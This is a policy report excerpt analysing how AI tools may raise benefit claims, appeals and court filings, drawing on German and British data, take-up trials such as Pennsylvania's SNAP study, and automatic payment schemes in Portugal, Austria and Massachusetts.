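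Nobody can determine how much of the increase each of these causes explains, because court statistics do not record whether AI wrote a filing. But judges in many places describe the same kind of document, and the increase is largest where applying is free and quick. AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise in urgent applications, though the evidence that it caused the rise in ordinary suits is much weaker.

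### Whether the extra cases succeed

Sell's figures for 2025 partly support the view that more objections show the law working as intended. Between a quarter and a third of completed objections led to a full or partial correction, as did about a third of suits. Mistakes or omissions by the office were decisive in 51 per cent of the successful objections. With so many challenges succeeding, people who used to accept a wrong decision and now challenge it are getting money they were always due.

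But the extra cases may be weaker than the old ones. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves a German claimant's chance of success. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2 per cent of the suits that ended with a court decision in 2025, down from 23.4 per cent in 2024 and 26.3 per cent in 2022, according to Medienservice Sachsen. This decline is poor evidence about AI, because suits often take more than a year and many decided in 2025 must have begun before the surge. The success rates for 2026 and 2027 will be more informative.

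Weak cases still take up court time because judges have to examine whatever the parties submit. In Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026), the justice minister of the German state of Saxony describes suits running to 300 pages and considers charging a fee. In an interview with Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases written with AI could block the courts. By 20 November the justice ministers of the German states were calling for countermeasures, possibly including a fee like the one Britain once introduced for employment tribunals. A fee would also deter people with good cases. The judges' association instead proposes an assisted online service that would guide people through an application.

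### How a backlog grows

Even a moderate surge can cause long waits if the office was already working at full capacity. Suppose an office decides 100,000 cases a year, has no backlog and starts to receive 120,000 a year. The backlog grows by 20,000 a year, so after two years 40,000 cases are waiting. A new applicant who joins the end of the queue waits for the office to clear those 40,000, which takes

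40,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.4 years, or nearly five months.

Longer requests can cause the same delay. If the office still receives 100,000 cases a year but each takes 20 per cent longer, it can decide only about 83,300 a year. After two years, about 33,300 cases are waiting, and at the slower pace the wait is again nearly five months.

| What changes | Decisions a year | Waiting after two years | Wait for a new case |
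|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more cases | 100,000 | 40,000 | 4.8 months |
| Each case takes 20% longer | 83,300 | 33,300 | 4.8 months |
| Both | 83,300 | 73,300 | 10.6 months |

A rise in claims combined with longer cases is much worse than either change alone, and half of the examples that Schmitz and colleagues collected involve both. Even if claims fell back to 100,000 a year and cases took only as long as they used to, the office would keep up with new claims but still have its backlog. To clear those 40,000 cases in two years, it would need to decide 120,000 a year, a fifth more than before.

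The social courts in North Rhine-Westphalia had 81,219 ordinary suits pending at the start of 2025 and 84,702 at the end. The opening backlog was about 15 months of work at the 2024 pace, and the closing backlog was about 16 months at the 2025 pace. The backlog grew partly because of new suits, but also because the courts completed only 62,755 suits, about 3,300 fewer than in 2024. Had they matched the 2024 total, the backlog would hardly have grown.

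Staffing explains some of this, at least in Duisburg. The court had the equivalent of 29.4 full-time judges in 2025, down from 31.3. New cases rose by 13 per cent, but cases per judge rose by 21. Urgent cases may also have taken judges' time away from ordinary suits. Duisburg's judges issued 387 orders in urgent cases, compared with 246 the year before, while their judgments in ordinary suits fell from 636 to 574. A surge in urgent applications may therefore make people with ordinary suits wait longer.

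Official averages can take a while to show this. The average length of a suit in Duisburg fell from 14.8 to 13.65 months in the same year that the backlog grew by 4.4 per cent. This average covers only finished cases, so it does not yet include those still in the queue.

### British appeals and disability claims

Appeals against British benefit decisions have risen by more than 60 per cent since 2022. AI is a plausible cause, because a chatbot can turn a refusal letter into grounds for appeal within a minute. But more people also received decisions they disliked, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that would increase appeals too.

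Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of living with a disability, is the clearest example. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, reports in *New disability benefit awards continue to fall* (2026) that new awards rose from about 19,000 a month before the pandemic to around 42,000 a month between September 2023 and September 2024. When awards double, refusals normally rise substantially too. If the same share of refused claimants appealed, appeals could rise by 60 per cent without any help from AI. The move from older benefits to Universal Credit also gave many people a new decision to dispute. In addition, 2022 may be a misleadingly low starting point because it came so soon after the pandemic.

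Based on awards and the approval rate, PIP refusals fell from roughly 36,000 a month at the peak to 32,000 a month in the three months to January 2026. This estimate is crude, partly because the award figures include some won on appeal. But if appeals kept rising while refusals fell, a larger share of refused claimants must have been appealing. That would make AI a more plausible cause, although delays between refusal and appeal could produce the same pattern for some months.

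New PIP claims fell from 74,000 a month around the peak to 64,000 at the end of 2025, whereas a simple flood of AI-assisted claims would have raised them. The approval rate, the share of assessments that end in an award, fell from 54 to 46 per cent. New awards dropped to 27,000 a month, 37 per cent below the peak. The falls in claims and the approval rate would together cut awards by about 26 per cent, and a growing queue of undecided claims explains some of the remaining drop.

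Chatbots spread and improved quickly over the same period. IFS does not discuss AI, and applications might have fallen further without it. But any claims AI added were too few to prevent the fall, and better-written forms did not raise the overall approval rate. PIP claimants usually have an assessment as well as a form to fill in, which limits the effect of good writing. A benefit awarded on the form alone would be more exposed to AI-written claims.

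Some people in the British debate say that claimants learn from AI and social media how to describe their condition in the words most likely to win an award. If this were both common and effective, the approval rate should have risen as the tools spread, but it fell by eight percentage points. The overall rate can't rule out that coaching helps the individuals who use it, or that it brings in people with weaker cases who are then refused. The nearest documented abuse in the collection by Schmitz and colleagues is in Brazil, where some people tried to get a temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. That is forgery, which is quite different from the help with wording that advice charities have given claimants for decades.

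Spending has not yet fallen with awards, because people tend to stay on PIP for years. Of those who started in 2017, 67 per cent were still receiving it five years later. IFS cites a forecast that assumes a meaningful decline in new applications but still shows spending on working-age disability benefits rising from £25 billion to £32 billion by 2029–30, in constant prices. If AI did lead to a surge in successful claims, the cost would likewise continue long after the surge had ended.

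### Data that would isolate AI's effect

Offices could separate AI's effect from the other causes much better with records they mostly already hold. They could start by publishing appeals as a share of unfavourable decisions, and claims as a share of people likely to qualify. That would remove the effect of an office making more decisions.

Courts could then compare people with and without a lawyer in the same kind of dispute. Both groups face the same economy and rules, so a jump in cases only among people without a lawyer would point towards AI. The comparison is imperfect because lawyers use AI too, and a shortage of lawyers leaves more people without one. Duisburg's mix of cases allows another check. Disputes between hospitals and insurers involve professionals on both sides, so free chatbots should have affected them much less than disputes over basic support.

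Researchers could also look for evidence of AI use in the filings themselves by taking a random sample from each year since about 2018, measuring the length of each filing and counting citations to judgments that do not exist. If they use AI-detection software, they should also run it on the older filings, because anything it flags from 2018 is a false alarm. Linking each filing to its result would show whether the additional claimants were entitled to anything and how much they received. Forecasters need that link to estimate the extra spending, though they can estimate the extra work without it.

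Measuring AI use in forms requires a different method, because an AI agent's entries look like anyone else's. Propel has proposed that applications show when an AI helped prepare them. This would provide a count, but applicants who expect reviewers to hold AI use against them would have a reason not to disclose it.

A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence than any of these. Researchers would offer an AI agent to a random half of a group of people who probably qualify for a benefit, then compare how many in each half applied and how many received an award. Economists have already run a similar trial in Pennsylvania, with human helpers instead of software.

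## The Pennsylvania food stamp trial: who claims when offered help

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports a 2016 trial that tested whether older people who were missing out on food stamps (SNAP) would claim them if someone told them about the programme or helped them apply. The trial covered about 32,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but not SNAP. The two programmes have similar income limits, so most of these people probably qualified. In 2012, 42 per cent of eligible older Americans received SNAP, compared with 83 per cent of all eligible people.

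A lottery divided them into three groups of equal size:

- **No contact.** This group could apply in the usual way.
- **Letter.** The state's secretary of human services wrote to explain that they probably qualified, and gave a number for the state benefit office. Anyone who had not called after eight weeks got a postcard.
- **Letter and help.** The letter and postcard were almost identical, but the number reached Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit. Its staff filled in and submitted the application, explained which documents to find, offered to check them and dealt with later questions from the state. For callers who went on to apply, this took 47 minutes on the phone on average.

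| Within nine months | No contact | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number | – | 29% | 30% |
| Applied for SNAP | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Enrolled in SNAP | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Share of applicants refused | 23% | 27% | 26% |
| Average award a month | $146 | $115 | $101 |

The letter alone nearly doubled enrolment, and the letter with an offer of help tripled it. Sending the letter cost about $1 a person and offering help about $7, or roughly $20 and $60 for each extra enrolment. Almost all of the extra enrolment came from people who phoned, since those who did not call enrolled at about the same rate as people who got no letter. The two groups were equally likely to call, but 45 per cent of those who reached a helper enrolled, against 23 per cent of those who reached the state office.

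A follow-up postcard also raised enrolment, from 9.2 per cent among people who got only the letter to 11.2 per cent among those who got both. About 90 per cent of the letters' effect remained after 23 months, so they did not merely bring forward claims that people would have made anyway.

Helpers persuaded more people to apply but did not make applications noticeably more likely to succeed. Refusals in the group with help were more often due to a withdrawal or a missed appointment, and less often due to ineligibility. For every 100 people contacted, offering help produced about 16 extra applications and 12 extra awards. A benefit office can therefore expect around 1.4 extra applications for each extra award, even when trained staff prepare them.

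### Who the extra claimants were

The extra claims were smaller than the average awards in the table, because the averages for the contacted groups include people who would have enrolled anyway. In the group with help, 17.6 per cent enrolled at an average of $101 a month. If 5.8 per cent would have enrolled without contact at $146, the other 11.8 per cent must have received about $79. The same calculation for the letter gives $78. The extra claimants therefore got a little over half the usual award, a lower proportion than the two-thirds implied by the British Pension Credit figures. Some payment records were missing, more of them in the group without contact, but Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found that the gap in awards remained after a cautious correction for this.

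The extra claimants were better off than people who enrolled without prompting. About 44 per cent of them received the minimum award of $16 a month, compared with about 20 per cent of those who enrolled unprompted, and SNAP pays less to people with more income. The extra claimants also had fewer chronic illnesses and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. However, enrolment rose most among older people, who tend to be poorer.

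The 70 per cent who never called looked needier than those who did. Their medical spending in the previous year averaged $13,656, against $7,316 for callers, and a model based on their records predicted a larger SNAP award for them. The post office returned fewer than 1 per cent of the letters, so most of these people presumably received theirs. Some may not have opened it, and others may have read it and decided, rightly or wrongly, that they did not qualify.

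### Whether ordeals keep out the right people

Economists have disagreed for decades about whom an ordeal keeps out. In 1982, Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that ordeals can help a government direct money to the people who need it most. Officials can observe someone's income but not how much that person could earn, and some people may work less to qualify. A requirement that takes up time deters people with higher potential wages more, because they give up more earnings to meet it. For example, a person who could earn $30 an hour gives up $150 to do five hours of paperwork, while one who could earn $8 an hour gives up $40. If the award is worth $100, only the second person will apply, and the government can pay more to those who still do.

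Kleven and Kopczuk added in 2011 that a government chooses how complex to make an application. Detailed questions help officials tell eligible people from ineligible ones, but they also discourage some eligible people from applying. On this view, some non-take-up is a by-product of accurate screening. A simpler form would bring in more eligible people but might also lead to more wrong awards.

Behavioural economists object that the neediest people often find paperwork hardest. Mullainathan and Shafir argue that poverty reduces mental "bandwidth", so someone worrying about rent and an illness has less attention left for a form, even one worth thousands of dollars. An ordeal would then keep out the people the benefit is meant for.

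The results from Pennsylvania fit part of each argument. Removing barriers mainly brought in people with smaller needs, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would expect. But their theory does not easily explain why poorer people had not already applied. An application took about five hours, which Finkelstein and Notowidigdo value at $75. A poorer applicant could expect about $4,800 over three years, even allowing for a one in four chance of refusal. If such people judged their prospects correctly, some other deterrent, such as stigma, would have to be equivalent to a charge of about $4,700. More plausibly, they did not know about the benefit or thought they had almost no chance of getting it.

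Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite an Indonesian trial in which recipients of a cash benefit were poorer when people had to apply than when the government screened everyone. But when American disability offices closed, the people who dropped out disproportionately had little education and low earnings. Whether an ordeal works as intended seems to depend on what it requires. Queuing is tiresome for everyone, while a complicated form is much harder for people who read poorly.

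### What an extra claim is worth

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compare the benefit to a person who claims only because of a letter with the cost to the government. If people already judge correctly whether a claim is worth the trouble, such a person gains almost nothing, because the award barely makes up for the effort of claiming. The government still has to pay the award and process the application, so encouraging claims would leave society worse off. If people underestimate what they are due, a letter can leave them much better off.

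Their estimate rests on the second case. It treats the five hours as the only cost of applying and divides applicants into a poorer group and a better-off group. With their figures filled in, the value to claimants of each dollar of public spending is

value = [a₁(b₁ − 75) + a₂(b₂ − 75)] ÷ [a₁(b₁ + 267) + a₂(b₂ + 267)].

Here *a* is the number of extra applications per person contacted, and *b* is an applicant's expected award over three years, allowing for refusals. Each application takes $75 worth of the claimant's time, and the government spends $267 processing it. For the letter, *a* = 0.04 and *b* = $4,806 in the poorer group, and *a* = 0.03 and *b* = $432 in the better-off group. The result is about 0.89.

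So for each dollar the government spends, claimants gain about 89 cents. Around 8 of the other 11 cents go on processing applications, and most of the rest is claimants' time. People who regard higher take-up as the law working as intended could reasonably accept this loss, since a dollar is usually worth more to a poor pensioner than to the average taxpayer. If stigma explains much of the reluctance to claim, claimants gain less.

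The value of a claim depends heavily on the size of the award, however. Claims from the poorer group alone are worth about 93 cents per dollar, but claims from the better-off group are worth only about 50 cents, because processing one costs more than half as much as the award. Software that makes small claims effortless would therefore tend to add the claims with the least value per dollar. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo estimate that even if applying were free and effortless for claimants, the overall value would rise only from 89 to 93 cents, because the office would still have to check each claim.

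Checking is hard to avoid for SNAP because, as Finkelstein and Notowidigdo point out in their working paper *Take-up and Targeting* (2018), the state has no existing record of who buys and cooks food together, which defines a SNAP household, or of all the savings and medical bills that affect an award. They also compare ordeals, meaning the hassle of applying, with an application fee. If people judged their prospects correctly, a fee could discourage low-value claims more efficiently, because hassle wastes the time of everyone who applies. Where people underestimate their chances, as they seem to have done in Pennsylvania, a fee would also deter claims worth making.

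The cost also falls on different budgets. The federal government paid for the benefits, and the calculation assumes that the state paid the administrative costs, about $178 a year for each recipient. New enrollees received about $1,300 a year on average, so Pennsylvania gained from encouraging claims. But a person who receives the $16 monthly minimum brings in only $192 a year, and a refused application brings in nothing. A state that received many weak applications from AI agents could lose money, especially now that states must pay a larger share of the administrative costs.

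### Newer trials of messages and help

Later trials have mostly found smaller effects. *An Assist in Getting Public Assistance* (Weixler, Valant and colleagues, March 2026) studied 1,443 Louisiana households that were applying for SNAP online and probably also qualified for WIC, which provides food for pregnant women and young children. Some applicants saw a link to the WIC application, others saw a button that sent their details straight to the WIC agency, and a control group saw neither.

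Without any prompt, 29 per cent applied for WIC. The link raised that by 9 percentage points and the button by 8. Enrolment rose by about 4 points in both groups, from 24 per cent, though the evidence for that increase was fairly weak. Each extra enrolment took about two extra applications. After the form, applicants still had to attend a clinic appointment with their documents, and staff did not always make the calls they were supposed to. The SNAP applications had similar problems, with a quarter of households turned down after missing an interview.

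Castell, Gurgand and colleagues (2025), in *Take-up of Social Benefits*, invited about half of a sample of 54,000 job seekers in France to a meeting with a social worker, who checked their eligibility for 15 benefits and helped with applications. About a fifth attended. Six months later, attending had raised the chance of receiving a new benefit by 29 per cent. In a separate trial, job seekers got an email with a link to an online calculator that estimated what they were due. Two-thirds clicked the link and 18 per cent completed the calculation, but the email had no significant effect on take-up.

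The meetings increased take-up of the benefits that social workers could apply for on the spot, particularly those with complicated forms. They had no effect on health benefits, which another agency ran. This suggests that completing the application mattered more than learning about the benefit. The people least likely to attend stood to gain most. Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting would have raised take-up of income benefits by 19 percentage points among people who did not attend, compared with 7 among those who did.

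*Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2025) reports four trials with 542,804 California households during the pandemic. Many had not filed a tax return and so risked missing stimulus payments and a larger child tax credit. Recorded calls raised filing by 0.14 percentage points, text messages by about 0.5 and emails by 1.9. Emails cost about 15 cents per extra return. Changing the wording of messages made little difference.

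Offering more help had little effect. When households could text back to ask for a call from a hotline, only 0.62 per cent did so. In another group, staff planned to phone everyone who did not opt out, but had time for only about half. They called 12,171 households and spoke to 1,072, and filing did not rise significantly. California Policy Lab's *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (2025), a summary of the journal article, notes that the proactive calls were not worth their cost. One likely reason the extra help had little effect is that these families could already use a simplified online form, which left less for a helper to do.

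Help by phone worked better for Californians who were losing Medicaid and could buy subsidised insurance instead. According to *Effect of Personalized Outreach on Medicaid to Marketplace Coverage Transitions*, emails had no effect, but personal calls combined with emails raised enrolment by 6.9 percentage points from a base of 14.5 per cent.

Older research on the Earned Income Tax Credit had already shown that reminders work much better for some groups than others. In one trial, letters to low-income people who filed tax returns raised claims by 22 percentage points, but the effect did not last into the following year, when people had to claim again. Castell and colleagues cite a later trial in which similar messages had no effect on people who had not filed before.

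| Trial | Offer | Extra claimants per 100 people offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, SNAP | Letter | 4.7 |
| Pennsylvania, SNAP | Letter and phone help | 11.8 |
| Louisiana, WIC | Link, or button to send details | about 4 |
| France, 15 benefits | Online calculator | no significant effect |
| France, 15 benefits | Meeting with a social worker | about 2 |
| California, tax payments | Recorded call, text or email | 0.1 to 1.9 |
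| California, health insurance | Personal calls and emails | 6.9 |

The figures measure slightly different things, such as tax returns in California and new awards in France. The French figure for meetings is low because most people did not attend.

A much larger SNAP trial is planned for Connecticut. *Increasing SNAP Enrollment Among Eligible Medicaid Beneficiaries* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes 250,000 Medicaid households, of which 40,000 would get a text message about SNAP and 10,000 would get a text that also offers help from a food charity. The plan was to send the texts between April and August 2026 and measure enrolment six months later. The trial is due to end in August 2027 and may show whether Pennsylvania's results hold for younger people and for texts instead of letters.

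### Letter or helper

Whether an AI agent is more like a letter or a helper depends on how much of the process it handles. A chatbot that only tells people what they qualify for is closest to the French online calculator, which had no measurable effect. An agent that submits a form and leaves the rest to the user is closest to Louisiana's button, which produced many applications and fewer awards. To match the Pennsylvania helpers, an agent would have to find and check the documents, then answer the office's questions weeks later.

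Current agents struggle with some of this and cannot attend an interview for the claimant. But an agent has advantages over a helper, since it costs little, works at any hour and can remind someone about a missing payslip many times. Guido, Maier and Martin (2026) argue in *Leveraging health care settings to strengthen trust in light-touch benefit outreach*, a reply to the California research, that messages fail when people do not know or trust the sender. Someone who already uses an assistant every day may therefore take its suggestion more seriously than an unexpected text.

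No trial has yet measured the effect of an AI agent on take-up, so any forecast has to rely on these results. A reasonable low figure is that 1 per cent of non-claimants respond, in line with the weaker messages in California and the French calculator. The letter in Pennsylvania and the prompts in Louisiana suggest a central figure of 5 per cent, and Pennsylvania's phone help suggests a high one of 12 per cent. These are shares of all non-claimants whose agent raises the subject, including the many who ignore it.

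Agents could exceed the high figure if they reached people who ignore letters. In Pennsylvania, 30 per cent of people called. If an agent got 60 per cent to respond, and they enrolled at the same rate as the callers who got help, the extra enrolment would also double, to about 24 per cent of non-claimants. Castell and colleagues found that the people who stayed away would have benefited more than those who came, which is some reason to take this scenario seriously. But it is a stress test, and no evidence shows that software can get 60 per cent of people to respond.

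SNAP take-up among older Americans, which was 42 per cent in 2012, can illustrate the effect on a budget. The calculation assumes that every non-claimant has such an agent and that new claimants receive 54 per cent of the usual award.

| Case | Non-claimants who respond | Take-up | Rise in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 42.6% | under 1% |
| Central | 5% | 44.9% | 4% |
| High | 12% | 49.0% | 9% |
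| Stress test | 24% | 55.9% | 18% |

If the extra people in the stress test were as needy as Pennsylvania's non-callers, their awards would probably be larger and spending would rise further. Even so, spending would rise far less than if everyone who missed out began to claim.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo studied people already enrolled in Medicaid, whom the state could therefore identify and write to. Only about a fifth of older people with low incomes who don't receive SNAP have Medicaid. The sample excluded Philadelphia, where Benefits Data Trust had already contacted people. Fewer than 3 per cent of those chosen had applied for SNAP or received it in the previous ten years, so they may have been unusually responsive to a first prompt. People who have heard about a benefit many times and still not claimed it are likely to respond less.

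The results probably apply best to other means-tested pensioner benefits that have low take-up, such as Pension Credit. They are a weaker guide to working-age benefits, where people's incomes change more often and offices may demand job searches or frequent reports. Older SNAP recipients in Pennsylvania usually kept their award for 36 months before renewing. Where claimants must renew every six months, more of the extra enrolment would fade unless the agent also handled renewals. Where the minimum payment is higher, marginal claimants would cost more than half as much as the average claimant.

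The trial also did not test a surge in applications. The offer of help led to about 1,700 extra applications over many months, few enough for the state to process as usual. If millions of people applied within a few weeks, staff would take longer to decide each claim, and some applicants would give up or miss a deadline. A national surge could raise take-up by less than the trial suggests while putting far more strain on offices.

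## Automatic payment in Portugal, Austria and Massachusetts

Even the applicants who got help in Pennsylvania had to make a phone call, find documents and answer the state's questions. Some governments have removed the need to claim. Portugal gives poorer households a discount on electricity without an application, and Austria refunds some overpaid income tax to people who file no return. For several years, Massachusetts chose a health plan for people who had qualified for free insurance but not picked one.

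An AI agent can at best make claiming effortless, so take-up under these automatic schemes is a rough upper bound on what agents could achieve. It is rough because a government can pay automatically only when it already holds the necessary information, whereas an agent could also use a person's own receipts and letters.

### Portugal's electricity discount

Portugal introduced its "social tariff", a discount on the network charge in electricity bills, in December 2010. A gas version followed in 2011, when the government raised VAT on both fuels to the standard rate. Customers had to apply and prove that they qualified, and few did. In 2014 the government widened eligibility, hoping to reach 500,000 households. A year later the discount reached only about 20 per cent of potential beneficiaries, according to Diário da República's *Portaria n.º 178-B/2016* (2016), the ordinance that set up the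 automatic system.

Since 1 July 2016, energy companies have sent customer data to DGEG, Portugal's energy directorate, which checks eligibility and lists the beneficiaries, according to DGEG's *Energy Consumer Protection Policies*. The check compares the data with tax and social security records through a platform that connects the agencies' databases. The European Institute of Public Administration's *ASET* describes the matching as completely anonymised. The Portugal News reported that customers would receive a notice and have 30 days to refuse the discount.

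About 110,000 households had the discount in 2015, according to The Portugal News, and more than 180,000 had it just before the change. *A Tarifa Social de Energia* (Osório de Barros, Leitão and Lopes, 2019), an evaluation for the economy ministry, found that 801,051 households had it by March 2017. The number had more than quadrupled in nine months but was still below the government's target of about one million.

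Automation explains only part of the rise. The plan announced in January 2016 also raised the income limits, according to *Automatic assignment of the social electricity rate* (2016), an article on the website of the Left Bloc, the party that proposed the change. If the earlier target of 500,000 was a good estimate of how many households qualified under the old limits, automation could have added at most 320,000 of the 620,000 new households. The other 300,000 would have come from the higher limits. This split is crude because the evaluators could not find out where the target came from.

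The number of households that qualify is also uncertain. Osório de Barros and colleagues estimate that about 960,000 Portuguese households were at risk of poverty. The number of households receiving the discount was 83 per cent of that figure, but they did not check whether the recipients were the households at risk. The number of recipients rose most in rural areas, which they attribute to people there not having heard of the discount.

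The electricity discount cost €37.7 million in the second half of 2016, or about €75 million a year. That is roughly €94 per household, and the true figure may be higher because some companies supplied no data. The cost of the gas discount grew even faster, from €58,324 in the second half of 2015 to €386,039 a year later, but remained tiny because many municipalities have no gas network.

Little of this appeared in the public accounts. Owners of conventional power stations and larger hydroelectric plants paid for the electricity discount, while all gas customers paid for the gas discount through network charges. Until 2016 the state funded a second discount on top of the social tariff. The new law abolished it but kept the total the same, so producers had to pay more per household and for more households.

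Osório de Barros and colleagues doubted that producers bore the cost in the end. They could not rule out that producers were recovering it through higher charges to distributors, and called on the energy regulator or DGEG to investigate. They also found no stated reason for funding gas and electricity differently. If producers did pass the cost on, other electricity customers, including households just above the income limit, paid for the rise in take-up, and a forecast limited to public spending would miss that cost.

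The matching also made mistakes. Distributors told the evaluators that restaurants, irrigation pumps and the shared areas of apartment blocks might be getting the discount, because one company's records did not separate domestic use reliably. DGEG said such cases were becoming less common. A benefit office might have caught some of them if customers had still had to apply.

### Austrian tax refunds without a return

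Austrian employers deduct income tax from each month's pay. People who work for only part of the year, or whose pay varies, often pay too much. Very low earners can also get back some of their social insurance contributions, which Austrians call negative tax. People used to have to request an assessment within five years to get this money. While preparing its 2015 tax reform, the government estimated that just over 1 million people had not collected refunds they were due.

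Since the second half of 2017, the tax office has carried out the assessment itself if a person meets these conditions:

- They have not filed a return by 30 June of the following year.
- Their only income is from employment or a pension.
- The tax office has their payslip data and any expenses that others must report, such as donations.
- The records show a refund, which must be at least €5 according to Landwirtschaftskammer Oberösterreich's *Automatische Steuergutschrift vom Finanzamt*, a guide from a regional chamber of agriculture.
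- The tax office knows their bank details.

A second rule covers people whom this test leaves out. Löger (2019), then the finance minister, told parliament that if someone has filed nothing by the end of the second year after the tax year, the tax office must make an assessment whenever its records show a refund is due. This first happened in 2019, for the 2016 tax year. The delay gives people with other deductions time to file, and 98 per cent of assessments take place within those two years. Anyone who later finds a missing deduction can file a return, and the office replaces the automatic decision.

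The government put the cost at €200 million a year from 2017, or about €200 for each person with an uncollected refund. *Tax Reform 2015-16* (2015), an overview in the bulletin of the Austrian research institute WIFO, gives the same figure.

Assessments rose from 3.69 million for the 2015 tax year to 4.10 million for 2016, according to Löger. The increase of 415,000 was less than half the million people the government had expected to reach, though the count came before the first use of the second rule. The same reform raised the maximum negative tax for employees from €110 to €400 a year and introduced one for pensioners, so more people were due a refund.

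The numbers have grown since. *Arbeitnehmerveranlagung* (2026), a report by the national statistics office, Statistik Austria, counts 5.05 million people with an assessment for 2023. This figure is not fully comparable with Löger's, and tax rules changed several times in between. Of the 5.0 million people whom Statistik Austria analysed in detail, 1.6 million (32 per cent) received their assessment automatically. The share was 53 per cent among pensioners and 23 per cent among employees.

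It is unclear whether the €200 million estimate was right. Refunds of all kinds came to €3.56 billion for 2023, but Statistik Austria gives no separate total for automatic ones. The best evidence on their size comes from 87,483 people who had filed a return the year before and then received an automatic assessment in 2017. They got €18.7 million, or €214 each, which is close to the average implied by the government's estimate. At that rate, 1.6 million automatic refunds would cost about €340 million. Not all of this would be extra spending, because some recipients would eventually have filed a return. Löger told MPs that the ministry could not determine the sums for several other groups they had asked about.

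By October 2025, 229,198 people who had paid tax on earnings of at most €11,693 still had no assessment for 2023. Unless they had other income, they were due a refund of that tax. Many may receive it later, because the rule for people who have filed nothing applies to 2023 only from the end of 2025.

Someone with deductions that the tax office doesn't know about, such as high medical bills, may get a small automatic refund and never learn that filing a return would have produced a larger one. An AI agent that read the person's bills could find the missing deductions. Agents could therefore raise payments even to people whom the state already pays, so Austria's automatic refunds are not a true upper limit.

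### Default health insurance in Massachusetts

The cleanest evidence comes from Massachusetts, which ended automatic enrolment without changing who qualified. *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Shepard and Wagner, 2022) studies Commonwealth Care, a state programme that ran from 2006 to 2013 and offered subsidised private insurance to adults on low incomes who could not get other coverage. People below the poverty line paid nothing.

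Applicants completed a six-page form, often with help from a social worker or hospital staff. The state then wrote to those who qualified and asked them to choose a plan by phone, by post or online. Until 2010, the state chose a plan for anyone below the poverty line who did not reply within 14 days. From 2010, people who did not reply got no insurance.

Shepard and Wagner compared new enrolment in this group with enrolment among slightly better-off people, for whom the state had never chosen a plan. The effect of the change is

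(poorest after − poorest before) − (better-off after − better-off before).

The second bracket removes anything that affected both groups, such as a change in the economy. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had until 2010.

New enrolment among the poorest immediately fell by 33 per cent and stayed down. Before the change, about a third of new enrollees had joined without replying, so the state lost almost exactly that group. When the state briefly restored the policy in late 2010, enrolment returned to its old level, then fell again when the policy ended in early 2011. The number of people choosing a plan themselves did not rise, which suggests that few had ignored the letter because they expected the state to choose for them.

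Shepard and Wagner calculate that this effect is as large as that of raising the annual premium by $470. They estimate that the lost insurance was worth $550 to $1,300 per person over a typical year. In other research, outreach and help raised insurance enrolment by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Stigma and ignorance of the programme are unlikely explanations because everyone had already applied, and fewer than 4 per cent had other insurance. Shepard and Wagner think inattention and forgetfulness fit the evidence best. Immigrants and people who showed signs of having moved often were also less likely to reply.

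The people who had joined by default were younger than those who chose a plan, and many were men aged 19 to 34. They were 33 per cent less likely to have a chronic illness, and their medical care cost 44 per cent less a month. They were also poorer and lived in more disadvantaged neighbourhoods. In Pennsylvania, the people who needed prompting were better off than those who enrolled unprompted. But both the default enrollees and the prompted ones cost less than other recipients, which is more useful for a budget forecast than their relative income.

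Keeping out people who cost little also saves little, which weakens the case for ordeals. Shepard and Wagner express this, apart from a correction for costs unrelated to value, as

gain from screening = value gap × (1 − β), where β = ρ × (σC ÷ σV).

The value gap is how much more insurance is worth, on average, to people who enrol than to people the extra step keeps out. The correlation between a person's value and cost is ρ, and σC and σV measure how widely costs and values vary. If everyone cost the same, β would be zero, and screening out people who value insurance less would work as Nichols and Zeckhauser argued. If ρ were 0.8 and costs varied 1.5 times as much as values, β would be 1.2 and the gain would be negative, meaning the extra step keeps out people whose insurance is better value for money.

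Shepard and Wagner estimate that people who did not reply cost 44 per cent less to treat than people who chose a plan, while insuring them was worth 34 per cent less to society. If insurance for someone who chose a plan cost $100 and was worth $100, insurance for someone who did not reply would cost about $56 and be worth about $66. In their main estimate, the extra step kept out the people whose insurance was worth more relative to its cost. They also find that each extra $1 million of public spending covers 55 to 66 per cent more people through automatic enrolment than through larger subsidies, because subsidies also go to people who would have enrolled anyway.

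If an AI agent completes an application but leaves the user to answer a later letter, up to a third of the people who qualify could still miss out on the benefit. Fewer should miss out if the agent can also read the letter and remind the user to reply.

### Size, speed and cost compared

| | Portugal | Austria | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Households up from 180,000 to 801,051 | Assessments up from 3.69 million to 4.10 million in the first tax year | New enrolment down 33% when automation ended |
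| Speed | Nine months | Larger rise over several years | Immediate |
| Cost per recipient | About €94 a year | About €200 a year (forecast) | 44% less medical spending than for people who chose a plan |

Automatic payment reaches far more people than letters or offers of help. If the 960,000 Portuguese households at risk of poverty are a fair proxy for those eligible, about 780,000 were missing out on the discount before the change. Afterwards, 620,000 more households received it, or about 80 for every 100 that had been missing out. In Austria, the first-year rise was about 40 for every 100 people with an uncollected refund. In Pennsylvania, where people still had to apply, the offer of help brought in 12 for every 100.

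Rule changes inflate both European figures, so I would treat 40 to 80 per 100 as a ceiling that agents are unlikely to approach soon.

Governments may also be more willing to automate entitlements that they can afford to pay in full. Portugal automated a discount that power companies funded, and Austria's €200 million was a small part of a €5.2 billion tax reform.

The Portuguese rise also did not leave caseworkers with a queue of applications. If agents had enrolled the same 620,000 households through individual claims, at Pennsylvania's rate of 1.4 applications per award, offices would have had to process about 870,000 applications in nine months.

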